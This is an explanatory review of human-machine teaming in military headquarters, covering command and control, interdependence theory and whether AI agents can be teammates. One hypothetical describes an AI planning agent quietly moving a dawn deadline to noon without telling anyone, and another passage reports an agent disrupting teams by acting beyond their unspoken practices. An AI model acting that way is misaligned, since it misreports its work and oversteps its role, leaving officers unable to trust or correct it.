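# Human-machine teaming in military operations: interdependence between people and AI agents in command teams

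## What human-machine teams are and what armed forces want from them

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that have to coordinate their work to complete a task. The machine may be a drone, a ground robot, or software, such as a program that drafts plans in a military headquarters. Researchers studied people working with automation in factories, hospitals and emergency services long before armed forces adopted the term. They ask how well the people and the machine do the job together, which can differ a good deal from how well the machine does it alone.

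### Command, control and the headquarters staff

Command is the authority to decide what a force will do and to give the orders. It belongs to a particular officer, who answers for the result. Control is the work of monitoring what happens after the order and adjusting, for instance by delaying an attack because a bridge has collapsed. Armed forces usually treat the two together as command and control, or C2.

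The commander of any sizeable force has a headquarters staff, whose members gather information, work out plans, write orders and keep track of events. The staff is divided into cells, some of which handle a subject, such as intelligence or supply, and others a period, such as today's fighting or next week's operation. The cells depend heavily on each other, since a plan of attack is useless if the supply cell cannot provide the fuel for it.

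A course of action (COA) is one possible plan for which units go where, when and for what purpose. A staff normally prepares several, tests each against what the enemy might do, and presents a comparison to the commander, who picks one or asks for more work.

In mission command, a leader states the intent and the limits and lets subordinates choose how to act. For example, a captain ordered to keep the enemy off a river crossing until dawn, without firing into the village beside it, may choose which bank to defend. The method suits fighting in which radios fail and the situation changes faster than commanders can issue orders, though whether a commander can extend it to a machine is a separate question.

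### Automation, autonomy and AI agents

Automation means that a machine carries out a task in a way people specified beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft at a set height. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automation, which depends on outside control, from autonomy, in which a system determines its own actions.

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, treats autonomy as relative, so one has to ask "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". By that test, a soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for protecting itself, even if it contains no AI.

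An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on its own outputs. Given a mission, an agent might draft a plan, run it through a simulation, find that the fuel gives out on the second day, and revise the plan. Its autonomy depends on its permissions, ranging from very little if an officer has to approve every step to a great deal if it can send orders to units.

### What counts as a team

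The National Academies define a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion", a definition taken from a 2007 paper by Cuevas and colleagues. The definition is broad, but it excludes equipment a soldier relies on, such as a rifle, a helmet or a map, because none of these has a part of the work that depends on the soldier's part. The committee also excludes a group of people who each report to a superior and receive separate orders. It rejects the idea that calling a person and an AI system a team gives them the same authority or responsibility, and it finds general agreement in the research that a human should be in charge.

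Other writers use "teaming" more narrowly and distinguish it from human-machine collaboration. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), divides the two by type of work. Collaboration covers thinking tasks, above all decisions, while teaming covers tasks in physical space and involves a feedback loop that changes how both the human and the machine behave. For example, an operator sends a drone into defended airspace under rules that limit what it does. The drone then classifies targets without further instruction, and its findings change what the operator does next. Artillery has no such loop, because a gun generates no information or behaviour that its crew must account for.

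The Geneva Centre for Security Policy study *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) places systems on a continuum from tool through collaboration to true team, according to the richness of the relationship between human and machine. A true team needs two-way communication, a shared picture of the situation, and tasks that pass back and forth as circumstances change. Project Maven, the Pentagon software that flags objects in surveillance footage, falls between tool and collaboration. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one, comes closer to a team without reaching it. The study criticises military writers for applying the word "teaming" to almost anything. Its main example is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), which describes teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into systems for fighting,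 a description that would include a drone pilot whose camera software recognises tanks.

The complaint is fair, since a term that covers every drone crew is of little use to a designer. But the Geneva test is so narrow that, according to the paper proposing it, the technology of early 2024 could not yet meet it. The broad definition is more useful for a headquarters. It includes planning software, which the RUSI and SCSP guide would class as collaboration, and it treats the quality of coordination as something to measure, not a requirement for counting as a team.

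### From "team player" to defence policy

Engineers were already discussing AI as a teammate for military operators in the mid-1990s. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Klein, Woods and colleagues, gave the idea its lasting form. It drew partly on the airliner cockpit, where advanced automation sometimes left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues started from what people do when they work together. People agree to cooperate, can predict and redirect each other, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share.

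The article describes a firsthand observation from an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the headquarters' large shared display. The display did not show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander had to call a particular staff member to check. Coordination of that kind takes time and attention even among people, and the article's ten challenges concern what a machine would need to do its share.

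The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored that work, but defence ministries adopted the idea as policy only later. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, cites a Pentagon article of November 2015 that presented teaming as the future of defence technology. The UK Ministry of Defence issued its concept note in May 2018, at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff. The note also loosened the ministry's definition of an autonomous weapon. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, notes that the ministry had previously counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". This very demanding standard is roughly what mission command asks of a human subordinate. Article 36 welcomed the change.

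Those who adopted human-machine teaming did not always keep the original idea. In the 2004 article, the needs of coordination shape the machine's design from the start. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, places teaming near the end of a pipeline, after the data and the algorithms, as the phase in which people turn the output into something usable.

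The British Army (2022) put "Generating Human-Machine Teams" on the cover of its approach to robotics. By May 2024 the British discussion had extended to headquarters. In *Decision-making*, a note for the Ministry of Defence's project on future command and control, Walker and Smeddle (2024) examined how people teamed with machines make decisions. In the United States, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. In October 2026 the US Army began setting up a new command for uncrewed and autonomous warfare. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, calls it the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, calls it the Futures and Autonomy Command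 and places it under a new Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole defense department.

### What armed forces say they want

The RUSI and SCSP guide and the Atlantic Council report give the fullest accounts of what armed forces want from human-machine teams. Both are based on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer, paid for the Atlantic Council report. They are good evidence of these aims, but they only weakly support the claim that the teams achieve them.

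Most accounts of what armed forces want from human-machine teams put faster decisions first. Software can sort sensor data, draft orders and match weapons to targets faster than a staff can, and a force that decides sooner can act before its opponent has adjusted. Kaushal and colleagues add that the advantage lies in controlling the tempo, so a force should speed up only where that helps it, a qualification that enthusiasts tend to omit.

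A second aim is to have more options. According to the same guide, machines should generate more and better courses of action than human planners could alone. Nurkin and Siegel describe how the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting tried this in wargames in 2023. Planners used language models, AI systems that produce text, to connect layers of information about a region and refine their plans. The organisers warned that the models made things up and that people still had to catch the fabrications.

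Armed forces also want mass, meaning large numbers in the field, from fewer people. The war in Ukraine explains much of this demand. Rickli and colleagues cite reports that Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month. No army can replace tanks or trained crews at that rate, so planners look to cheap machines that a few people can direct. A US research programme called OFFSET aimed to let small infantry teams control up to 250 air and ground vehicles. The US Navy's Task Force 59, an experimental unit in the Gulf, had a more modest use for uncrewed boats, which was to extend surveillance. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the 5th Fleet, which set up the task force, said each small boat could extend the surveillance network's reach by thirty kilometres. Staffs could also shrink if software takes over their routine work. It is less certain that whole armies would shrink, because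 machines need people to repair and supply them.

Armed forces hope that human-machine teams will make them more resilient, meaning able to keep working after a plan has failed or communications links have gone. With planning software, a small unit cut off from higher headquarters could organise its own supply and coordinate with its neighbours, work that now needs a large staff. This fits mission command well. The same tools can also centralise control. Kaushal and colleagues report that China's People's Liberation Army has mostly emphasised decision aids that let senior headquarters control units in the field more directly.

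The last aim, that people should keep judgement over the use of force, limits the others. A Pentagon directive of 2012 required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that rule, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not need constant hands-on control. The National Academies argue that the concern extends well beyond weapons, because many kinds of AI recommendation may lead to the use of force. By that argument, the concern applies even to a program that only drafts plans.

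Military practice is still changing. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* (2026) describes agents that do specialised cyber work under supervision, while commanders decide which operational risks a machine may handle. Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI.

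### Where the aims conflict

Suppose a brigade headquarters learns that an enemy column will reach a river in sixty minutes. Working by hand, the staff needs forty-five minutes to prepare three courses of action, which leaves the commander fifteen minutes to choose, or five for each plan. With an AI agent that produces ten plans in five minutes, the commander would have fifty-five minutes before the same deadline, or five and a half for each plan, slightly more than before. But the argument for speed is that the brigade should use the saved time to strike first. If it commits after twenty minutes, the commander has fifteen minutes for ten plans, or ninety seconds each. The commander could study only three of the ten, but in a hurry the software would probably be what picks those three.

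A NATO working group, whose findings the National Academies summarise, set out conditions for meaningful human control. The person needs freedom of choice, the means to influence the system, an understanding of the situation, the ability to predict what the system will do, and time to engage with it and alter its behaviour. Ninety seconds might be enough time for a simple plan, but probably not for an attack near a village.

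American policy currently leans towards speed. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense is now called, tells the force to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people intend. That instruction concerns how quickly the department fields AI, and a careful commander could still use the software slowly. But the department also orders officials to track operational cycle times, and one of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The unclassified text neither repeats nor repeals the 2012 rule on human judgement, but it directs officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the new priorities.

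Mass and resilience can conflict too. A headquarters that has halved its staff because software does the routine planning has fewer people who can plan when the software fails. The remaining operators also become more valuable targets, and Kaushal and colleagues expect an enemy who cannot beat the machines to attack the operators instead.

### Working alone or working with people

These conflicts contribute to a disagreement about what engineers should build. There are three arguments for machines that work alone. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that has to wait for instructions is then useless. Operators have limited attention, and every machine that needs supervision uses some of it. If speed wins battles, each pause for a human answer is a disadvantage.

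Those who favour machines built for joint work reply that autonomy changes the human part of the task but does not remove it. Somebody still has to set the aim, coordinate the machine's actions with those of other units, and deal with the cases it handles badly. Klein and colleagues observed that making an agent more adaptable can also make it less predictable, so a more capable machine may be harder to work with. For this reason, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues put interdependence between people and machines at the centre of design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. AI agents can now do much more unaided than anything Klein and colleagues considered in 2004, which strengthens the case for machines that work alone but also makes poor coordination more harmful. Engineers have to decide whether to build the machine to work alone and add the links to people afterwards, or to build it from the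 start to work with them.

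## Interdependence and what counts as teamwork

An engineer building a machine for joint work first has to know which parts of the work are joint. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, answered this in general terms in 2021 by defining teamwork through interdependence. They argue that this idea can also connect separate lines of research on autonomy, trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next).

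### Two criteria for teamwork

Johnson and Bradshaw begin with joint activity, in which what one party does depends on what another does. They take the concept from the linguist Herbert Clark and illustrate it with a sheet of music that one performer can play as a solo or two can play as a duet. The notes are the same, but duet players also have to keep time with each other and recover together when one makes a mistake.

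Joint activity counts as teamwork if the parties intend to work together towards a common goal and the way they do the work makes them interdependent. Two chess players are interdependent but do not intend to work together towards a common goal. Two cooks who each prepare a complete dish for the same charity dinner, in separate kitchens, do have that intention, but the way they work hardly makes them interdependent.

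Members of a team also tend to share a group identity and a commitment to the group. Uniforms and team names reinforce the identity but do not create it, because it depends on how the members see themselves. Members show commitment when they give up personal aims that conflict with the team's. Johnson and Bradshaw think it would be odd to describe paying a shop assistant as teamwork, since the connection ends with the sale.

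They leave it unclear whether a team must have these two features. The word "tend" suggests that identity and commitment are typical of teams but not required. But the customer and the assistant both want to complete the sale, and neither can do it alone, so only the absence of identity and commitment can exclude them from being a team. This matters for machines, because it is easier to give a machine a share of the work than to say in what sense it could intend anything or be loyal. The two main criteria matter most to a designer, because someone has to design the joint part of a sale properly whether or not the people involved are a team.

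### Where interdependence comes from

Johnson and Bradshaw trace interdependence to a "skeletal plan", a rough outline of what a group intends to do, which its members fill in and change as they go. A common goal is not enough for interdependence without such a plan. For example, two people who both want world peace are not a team until they start working toward it together.

Shared goals set what the plan aims to achieve. The plan must also meet the requirements of the work, such as the order of tasks and whether a task needs more than one person, which can differ between day and night or in bad weather. Relations between the parties also affect the plan. For example, a supervisor might assign two people to a job that one could do because the second will learn from it, or keep two people apart because they are not getting on.

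Johnson and Bradshaw also count the chain of command among these relational requirements, which matters in a headquarters. Suppose a supply officer has the fuel and trucks to resupply a battalion but may not release them without the operations officer's approval. The need for approval comes entirely from the rules about who may decide what, so it remains even if an AI agent can plan the resupply in seconds.

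The finished outline contains individual requirements, which one party can meet alone, and joint requirements, which a party can meet only by taking another party into account. Flying an aircraft may be an individual requirement. Lifting one side of a heavy table is a joint requirement, and so is watching teammates to help when they get into trouble. The parties are interdependent while they carry out the joint requirements.

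Suppose a battalion has to cross a river before dawn. Engineers build a bridge, artillery fires smoke shells to hide it, and tanks cross. Driving a tank is an individual requirement, but timing the smoke is a joint one, because smoke that arrives before the bridge is ready would reveal the crossing site to the enemy. If the wind rises and makes smoke useless, that joint requirement disappears. The artillery might fire at the far bank instead, and the gunners would then need to know exactly when the first tank reaches it. The goal would be the same, but the gunners would need different information from different people.

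Taskwork is the part one party can do alone, such as hammering a nail, and teamwork is the action and support needed to meet joint requirements. The same action can be either. For example, opening a door is taskwork when done for oneself and teamwork when done for a friend. Johnson and Bradshaw acknowledge using "teamwork" both for a kind of activity and for the things people do to make that activity succeed, chiefly by letting others observe, predict and direct them. An activity can therefore be teamwork in the first sense even if nobody does the things it needs to succeed.

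### Required and optional interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) formally defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. These dependencies can be required ("hard") or optional ("soft").

A required dependency arises because somebody lacks a capacity, meaning the full set of knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an activity demands. A robot that knows where the refrigerator is, how to open it and how to pick up a can still lacks the capacity to fetch a drink if its battery will not last the trip. In optional interdependence, the parties could manage separately but see a chance to do the work better, faster or more reliably together. The 2014 examples are everyday remarks, such as telling a colleague that one is running late, warning somebody about a step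 or mentioning that it has started to rain. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer might tell the supply cell, without being asked, that a road has flooded.

Johnson and colleagues report from experience, without measuring it, that the handling of optional interdependence often distinguishes great teams from good ones. This is plausible partly because people notice when a required relationship breaks down and the work stops, but may never notice a missing optional one, because the work continues only slightly worse.

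An experiment with a cooking game shows how easily this happens. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) paired people with four AI agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players put onions in a pot, cook soup and serve it. The researchers recorded a "constructive interdependence" whenever one player's action enabled a later action by the other that contributed to a soup. Leaving an onion on the counter for a partner who then cooks it would count, but passing the same onion back and forth would not. The experiment used two kitchens, one where the players had to work together to make soup and one where either could make it alone.

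The correlation between the team's score and the amount of constructive interdependence was 0.81 where the players had to cooperate (1 is a perfect correlation), but only 0.19 where cooperation was optional. In the kitchen where it was optional, people often tried to start an exchange, but the agents did not take up 70 to 98 per cent of these attempts. When the researchers paired agents with copies of themselves, two of the four types earned the same score of 120 in that kitchen, although one pair averaged about ten constructive interdependencies and the other fewer than two.

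The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because no soup can be made in the first kitchen without a handover. The low correlation is more informative, because it means a team can get a respectable score even when one partner ignores every offer of help. The measure also misses much of what the 2014 paper calls optional interdependence, since warnings and progress reports don't involve moving ingredients.

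### Dependence, coordination and a different use of the word

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) consider the common definition of interdependence, that two parties depend on each other, too simple. *Coactive Design* uses "dependence" for a lack of capacity and "interdependence" for the relationship that the parties set up to deal with that lack.

The guide dog is the clearest of the 2014 examples. A blind person's inability to see the way is a dependence, and a relationship with a guide dog remedies it. But the person then has to control where the dog goes, a need that exists only while they have the dog. Similarly, a staff that adopts planning software because it is short of time must then tell the software what only the staff knows and check its output.

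Interdependence also requires a connection that works for both parties. A railway engine supplies the power that a cargo car lacks, and the car supplies the space for goods that the engine lacks. They need each other only because the job is to move cargo; otherwise, the engine could leave by itself. To do that job together, they need a coupling that fits both vehicles. As Johnson and Vera put it, one party can give only if the other can take, so a warning on a radio channel that nobody monitors doesn't help anyone.

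Coordination is distinct from both dependence and interdependence. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, defines it as "managing dependencies between activities". For example, a tank company needs fuel, which is a dependence. Its standing arrangement with a supply unit, in which the company reports its consumption and the unit meets it at an agreed place, is interdependence. When they radio each other one night to move the meeting place two kilometres south, they are coordinating.

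Malone and Crowston deliberately define coordination broadly enough to include competitors and people with conflicting interests. If three workers need the same machine, they can use it in order of arrival, keep to fixed time slots, bid against each other or let a manager decide. None of these methods requires them to want the same thing. People can therefore coordinate without working as a team, though teamwork always needs some coordination.

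William Lawless of Paine College in Georgia uses "interdependence" in a sense that conflicts more directly with Johnson and Bradshaw's. In *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026), he applies it to teammates, rivals, predators and their prey, and even self-awareness. He models teams on the uncertainty relations of quantum physics, so that as uncertainty about a team's structure shrinks, uncertainty about its productivity grows. He also defines command decision-making as top-down leadership that reduces interdependence, whereas Johnson and Bradshaw treat the chain of command as a source of interdependence.

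Suppose a commander orders one company to hold the near bank of a river until another has crossed. The order creates a joint requirement in Johnson and Bradshaw's sense, but it reduces interdependence as Lawless defines it, because the companies can no longer arrange the crossing between themselves. The disagreement is largely about words, since Lawless is concerned with how freely members organise themselves, while Johnson and Bradshaw are concerned with what each party needs from the others. Lawless's evidence consists of three case studies, including a seven-year dispute between two US federal agencies, and comparisons based on United Nations and World Bank data. This evidence might bear on whether armies should delegate more, but a designer can't use it to work out what a planner and a planning program need from each other. Johnson and Bradshaw's narrower meaning is better for that purpose.

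### Boundary cases

Johnson and Bradshaw test their criteria on ordinary activities, most of which fail at least one of them.

| Activity | Do the parties pursue a common goal together? | Does the work make them interdependent? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking alone | No | No | Independent activity |
| Playing a duet | Yes | Yes | Teamwork |
| Two sides in a football match | No, each wants the other to lose | Yes | Competition, with teamwork inside each side |
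| Members of a running club | They meet for company | Hardly, since each runs alone | Social activity |
| Drivers on a busy road | No, they have separate destinations | Yes, and traffic rules manage it | Cooperation under norms |

People can move easily between these categories. Two drivers who use eye contact and hand signals to change lanes safely come close to joint work for a few seconds. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) saw no teamwork among ordinary drivers, even though signs and rules coordinate them, but did see it among drivers who decide to travel as a convoy. The road and vehicles may be the same, but convoy drivers share a plan, and if one breaks down, the others have to respond.

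Military cases are harder. Two enemy patrols in a firefight are constantly interdependent, because where one can move depends on where the other is shooting. They have no common goal, so Johnson and Bradshaw would call this competition. If the patrols agree to stop firing for an hour so that both can collect their wounded, they have a common goal and a plan with joint requirements, such as who moves first and which signal ends the truce. For that hour they meet both main criteria, although nobody would say they share an identity. As with the customer and the shop assistant, the criteria are better for identifying joint work than for identifying teams.

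Two drones from different units might fly over the same valley, one below 300 metres and the other above 400. They are not independent, because either could wreck the other by leaving its height band. But as long as both stay in their bands, neither operator needs to know about the other's mission. This is traffic, coordinated by a rule that divides up the airspace. It becomes teamwork if one drone has to find a target for the other (required interdependence), or if one operator passes on the position of a radio jammer that the other would probably have found anyway (optional interdependence).

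The case closest to headquarters work is a planner revising an AI agent's course of action. Suppose the agent proposes moving a brigade over a river in two nights, with the tanks crossing a bridge that the planner has just heard cannot bear them. The planner rules out the bridge. The agent's new timetable leaves the artillery short of ammunition on the second morning, so the planner accepts a later start to avoid the shortage. Each step depends on the one before, so this is teamwork, provided the agent can share a goal in whatever sense the first criterion requires.

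Now suppose the planner is busy and forwards the first draft unread. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian parallel. One person asks a chatbot for an email to a doctor and sends the text unchanged, while another judges the reply, refines the request and repeats this until the text is right. The paper calls the first person's work loosely integrated with the machine's and the second person's closely integrated.

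The plan required joint work even though the busy planner did none, because only the planner knew about the bridge and only a correction could get that knowledge into the plan. The activity was therefore teamwork in Johnson and Bradshaw's first sense. A designer who looks only at what users of a planning tool do will miss such requirements, since the users may be skipping them.

### Why teamwork can look wasteful

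Joint work often takes more effort than working alone, with no visible benefit. Johnson and Bradshaw compare this to insurance. In the short run, policyholders will probably pay more in premiums than they receive in claims, and the policy's value shows only when disaster strikes. Likewise, a good copilot monitors the pilot, checks the flight path and stays ready to act, but if the pilot makes no mistakes, the flight ends just as it would have with an inattentive copilot. Malone and Crowston similarly call good coordination "nearly invisible". People notice coordination when it fails, such as when passengers are stuck on a runway because the airline has no gate for them.

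A trial in which nothing goes wrong therefore can't measure the value of teamwork. It will usually favour the arrangement with the fewest people and checks.

In a 2013 contest for simulated disaster robots, the team of Johnson and colleagues gave its operator several ways to move the robot's arms. In five attempts to connect a hose, the operator used a virtual arm on the screen for 99 per cent of arm commands. The team reports that it would have failed three of the five attempts without an older method, which moves each joint separately. A designer seeking efficiency would have removed that method because it was so rarely used.

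The insurance argument can justify almost anything, since even a superfluous officer in a headquarters could be called a precaution. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues trained three types of agent with an extra reward for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more, but their scores stayed about the same. A defender of teamwork could take this as evidence that the extra cooperation doesn't reduce performance, while a sceptic could conclude that it is useless. Because the cooking game used in the experiments has no emergencies, the results can't settle whether the extra cooperation is valuable as insurance.

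Applying this argument requires numbers. Suppose a planner needs ten minutes to check each plan from an AI agent and finds a serious error in one plan out of fifty. The staff then spends 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, for each error it catches. That time is well spent if the error would have put tanks on a bridge that can't hold them, but hard to justify if it would have delayed a fuel truck by an hour. Johnson and Bradshaw recognise that balancing protection against the resources it requires is a separate problem. They explain why the protection should be counted but don't provide the amounts.

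### Whether the definition is too broad

Johnson and Bradshaw accept that even hammering is potentially teamwork if a friend may have to hold the nail. They say that any taskwork can become teamwork, and vice versa. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), a later paper from their institute, goes further and recommends that engineers design all work as joint work, with a single worker as the limiting case. A concept this broad might give designers no guidance.

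A common goal can also be defined broadly or narrowly. The two drones in the valley belong to the same army and, in the broadest sense, both serve its purpose. If that counts as a common goal, then every soldier is on a team with every other, and following the airspace rule is teamwork.

The skeletal plan addresses the second problem by requiring a specific plan, rather than just a general goal, in which to look for joint requirements. The plan for one drone's flight may mention the other drone only through a height limit, while the plan for the whole operation may connect them closely. Both descriptions are correct, and a designer can choose the one that fits the system being built. However, nobody can say whether the drones are a team until the plan is specified.

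On the first problem, Johnson and Bradshaw would reply that the alternatives are vaguer. They single out the instruction to keep humans "in the loop", which gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build. Interdependence at least leads to specific questions about who needs what from whom, and different answers call for different mechanisms. The 2022 paper contrasts two people lifting a couch, who need a signal to start together, with two people sharing a hammer, who only need to know when it is free. Johnson and Vera add the case of a platoon that has crossed a bridge only when its last member has. Its commander needs to know about the slowest soldier, so software that reports the platoon's average progress would not help.

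Johnson and colleagues also let the designer choose which relationships to support, and warn that too much information can do as much harm as too little. Their institute has since made the concept of interdependence precise enough to program. *Interdependence design principles in practice* describes "joint activity graphs", which break an activity into parts, specify how the results of the parts combine and record which parts need output from which others. Uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles used these graphs in games of capture-the-flag to adjust when their team or surroundings changed. This is good evidence that the concept can guide engineering, but weaker evidence about staffs, because a game between vehicles has nothing like the informal knowledge and rank that shape work in a headquarters.

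The definition is therefore broad, but it still helps a designer find joint requirements. It does not rank them, and a brigade staff working on a single attack could list hundreds. In the 2014 method, the designer also has to choose a mechanism for each relationship worth supporting, and Johnson and colleagues expect this step to remain "more of an art than a science".

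## Whether an AI agent can be a member of a team

A planner who revises a course of action with an AI agent is doing joint work. But Johnson and Bradshaw's definition also requires both parties to intend to work towards a common goal, and it is not obvious that a program can intend anything. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces this doubt to two American pioneers of interactive computing. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined a computer that would join people in making decisions, much as a colleague does, while Douglas Engelbart wanted machines that extended a person's own abilities.

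Researchers still disagree about whether an AI agent can be a member of a team. In June 2025 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* The title presents this as a design choice, whereas much of the older argument is about what machines are.

### Intention, identity and commitment

Suppose an officer asks an agent to plan a river crossing that finishes before dawn. The agent compares routes, drops one that takes too long and tries another. It pursues a goal in the sense that it adjusts its steps to reach a particular result. But it has no stake in that result, and would also plan a crossing that finished at noon if the officer asked for one.

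Cohen and Levesque, who used convoys to explain teamwork, define intention in a way that engineers can test without settling whether an agent has a mind. People who share a goal have to tell each other if they come to believe it is out of reach, instead of simply stopping. An agent that finds no route to get the tanks over by dawn passes the test if it reports this, and fails if it changes the deadline to noon without telling anyone.

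However, the test works only for a goal that someone has written down. The officer also wants the crossing to support a morning attack and the village by the river to survive, but may not have typed either goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) ask whether people and AI are supposed to share the goal of a single task or of the whole team, which the usual definitions don't specify. An agent can share the goal of producing a timetable that ends before dawn much more easily than the goal of winning a battle with acceptable losses.

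A program's use of "we" in its reports is little evidence that it sees itself as a member of a group. People, though, readily feel that they are in a team with a machine. *Can computers be teammates?* (1996) reports a laboratory experiment in which Clifford Nass and colleagues varied whether 56 participants shared a team identity with a computer and whether they depended on it. Those who depended on the computer came to regard it as part of their team and were more open to its influence. A shared identity alone had no such effect. Since a 1996 computer could produce this feeling of teamwork, the feeling is poor evidence that a machine is a member of the team.

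It is harder for a machine to be committed to a team. An agent that runs all night doesn't sacrifice anything, as a signaller does by going without sleep to stay at the radio for a second night. Software can meet the team's need for someone to answer the radio, but the team also benefits from the signaller's concern for the group, which goes beyond following orders.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that worked in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account and could file bug reports or schedule meetings without being asked. Interviews with 17 users from 11 teams found that the agent disrupted work because it could not grasp the teams' unspoken practices, and that users wanted it to earn autonomy gradually. The interviews suggest that the agent had a colleague's access but lacked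 a colleague's social obligations, though they can't show how often it disrupted work.

An agent can therefore meet the intention criterion in a functional sense, at least for a narrow goal. It does not have identity or commitment as humans do, but Johnson and Bradshaw do not clearly require either.

### The case against "teammate"

Nass himself came to doubt that machines belong in teams. In 2007 he and Victoria Groom used research on human teams to assess whether robots could be teammates. They argued that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, meaning internal pictures of the task and of their partners. They predicted that people would distrust and reject such robots, and suggested looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

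Despite the prediction, 31 per cent of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. But Groom and Nass's point about the self is harder to dismiss, because an agent has nothing of its own at stake.

A commander can hold a staff officer accountable for supplying false ammunition figures by questioning, retraining or dismissing the officer, but an AI agent loses nothing when it is switched off. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities, similarly argues that when a machine fails, the people who relied on it may suffer but the machine does not.

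Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, shares these doubts and advises designers to build "supertools", which automate a great deal while leaving people in control. A digital camera, one of his examples, sets focus and exposure but leaves the photographer to frame the picture and press the button. He argues that designers who aim for a teammate imitate people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge amounts of data. A supertool for a headquarters might be a map on which an officer drags the crossing site upstream and immediately sees the effect on fuel and timing, without having to converse with it.

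The worry about imitation has some support. According to *Foundational concepts*, engineers who borrow ideas from human teams often keep outward features, such as a voice or eye contact, but lose what matters, such as sensitivity to a partner's vulnerability. The developers of the agent that Qadri and colleagues studied instructed it to adopt a friendly persona so that people would engage with it as a teammate. *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a review of decision support by Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes a "fluency trap", in which trust rises but decisions don't improve. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects even to the word "partner", because he says people's feelings have to be considered, while with AI only the answers matter.

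Shneiderman's comparison with a camera is less convincing for an agent that works for hours while the officer using it sleeps. A photographer presses the button for each picture, but the officer may see only the finished plan, after the agent has made hundreds of choices.

### What the label does to people

Researchers have also tested whether the word "teammate" changes how people behave. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues (see *Foundational concepts*), participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system, and treated it either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those who treated it as a teammate sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to the machine as to the person, but they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to people. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), a study of people solving mysteries with AI, those who saw the AI as a teammate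 or colleague felt more cohesion and talked to it more collaboratively. Since this finding rests on how people perceived the AI, a good conversation may have led them to see it as a teammate, rather than the reverse.

In *What's in a Name?*, published in *Human Factors* in June 2026, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson distinguished how people see an AI from what others call it. They first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. The more these employees regarded their AI as a teammate, the more they attributed agency (planning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience to it. Those who saw more agency in the AI also tended to find it more useful and easier to use.

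The researchers then ran an experiment in which 485 students imagined a newcomer joining their team. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, and was described as either a "teammate" or "support". Students rated the AI teammate 4.68 out of 7 for agency and the AI support 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The label made no difference to how students saw a human newcomer.

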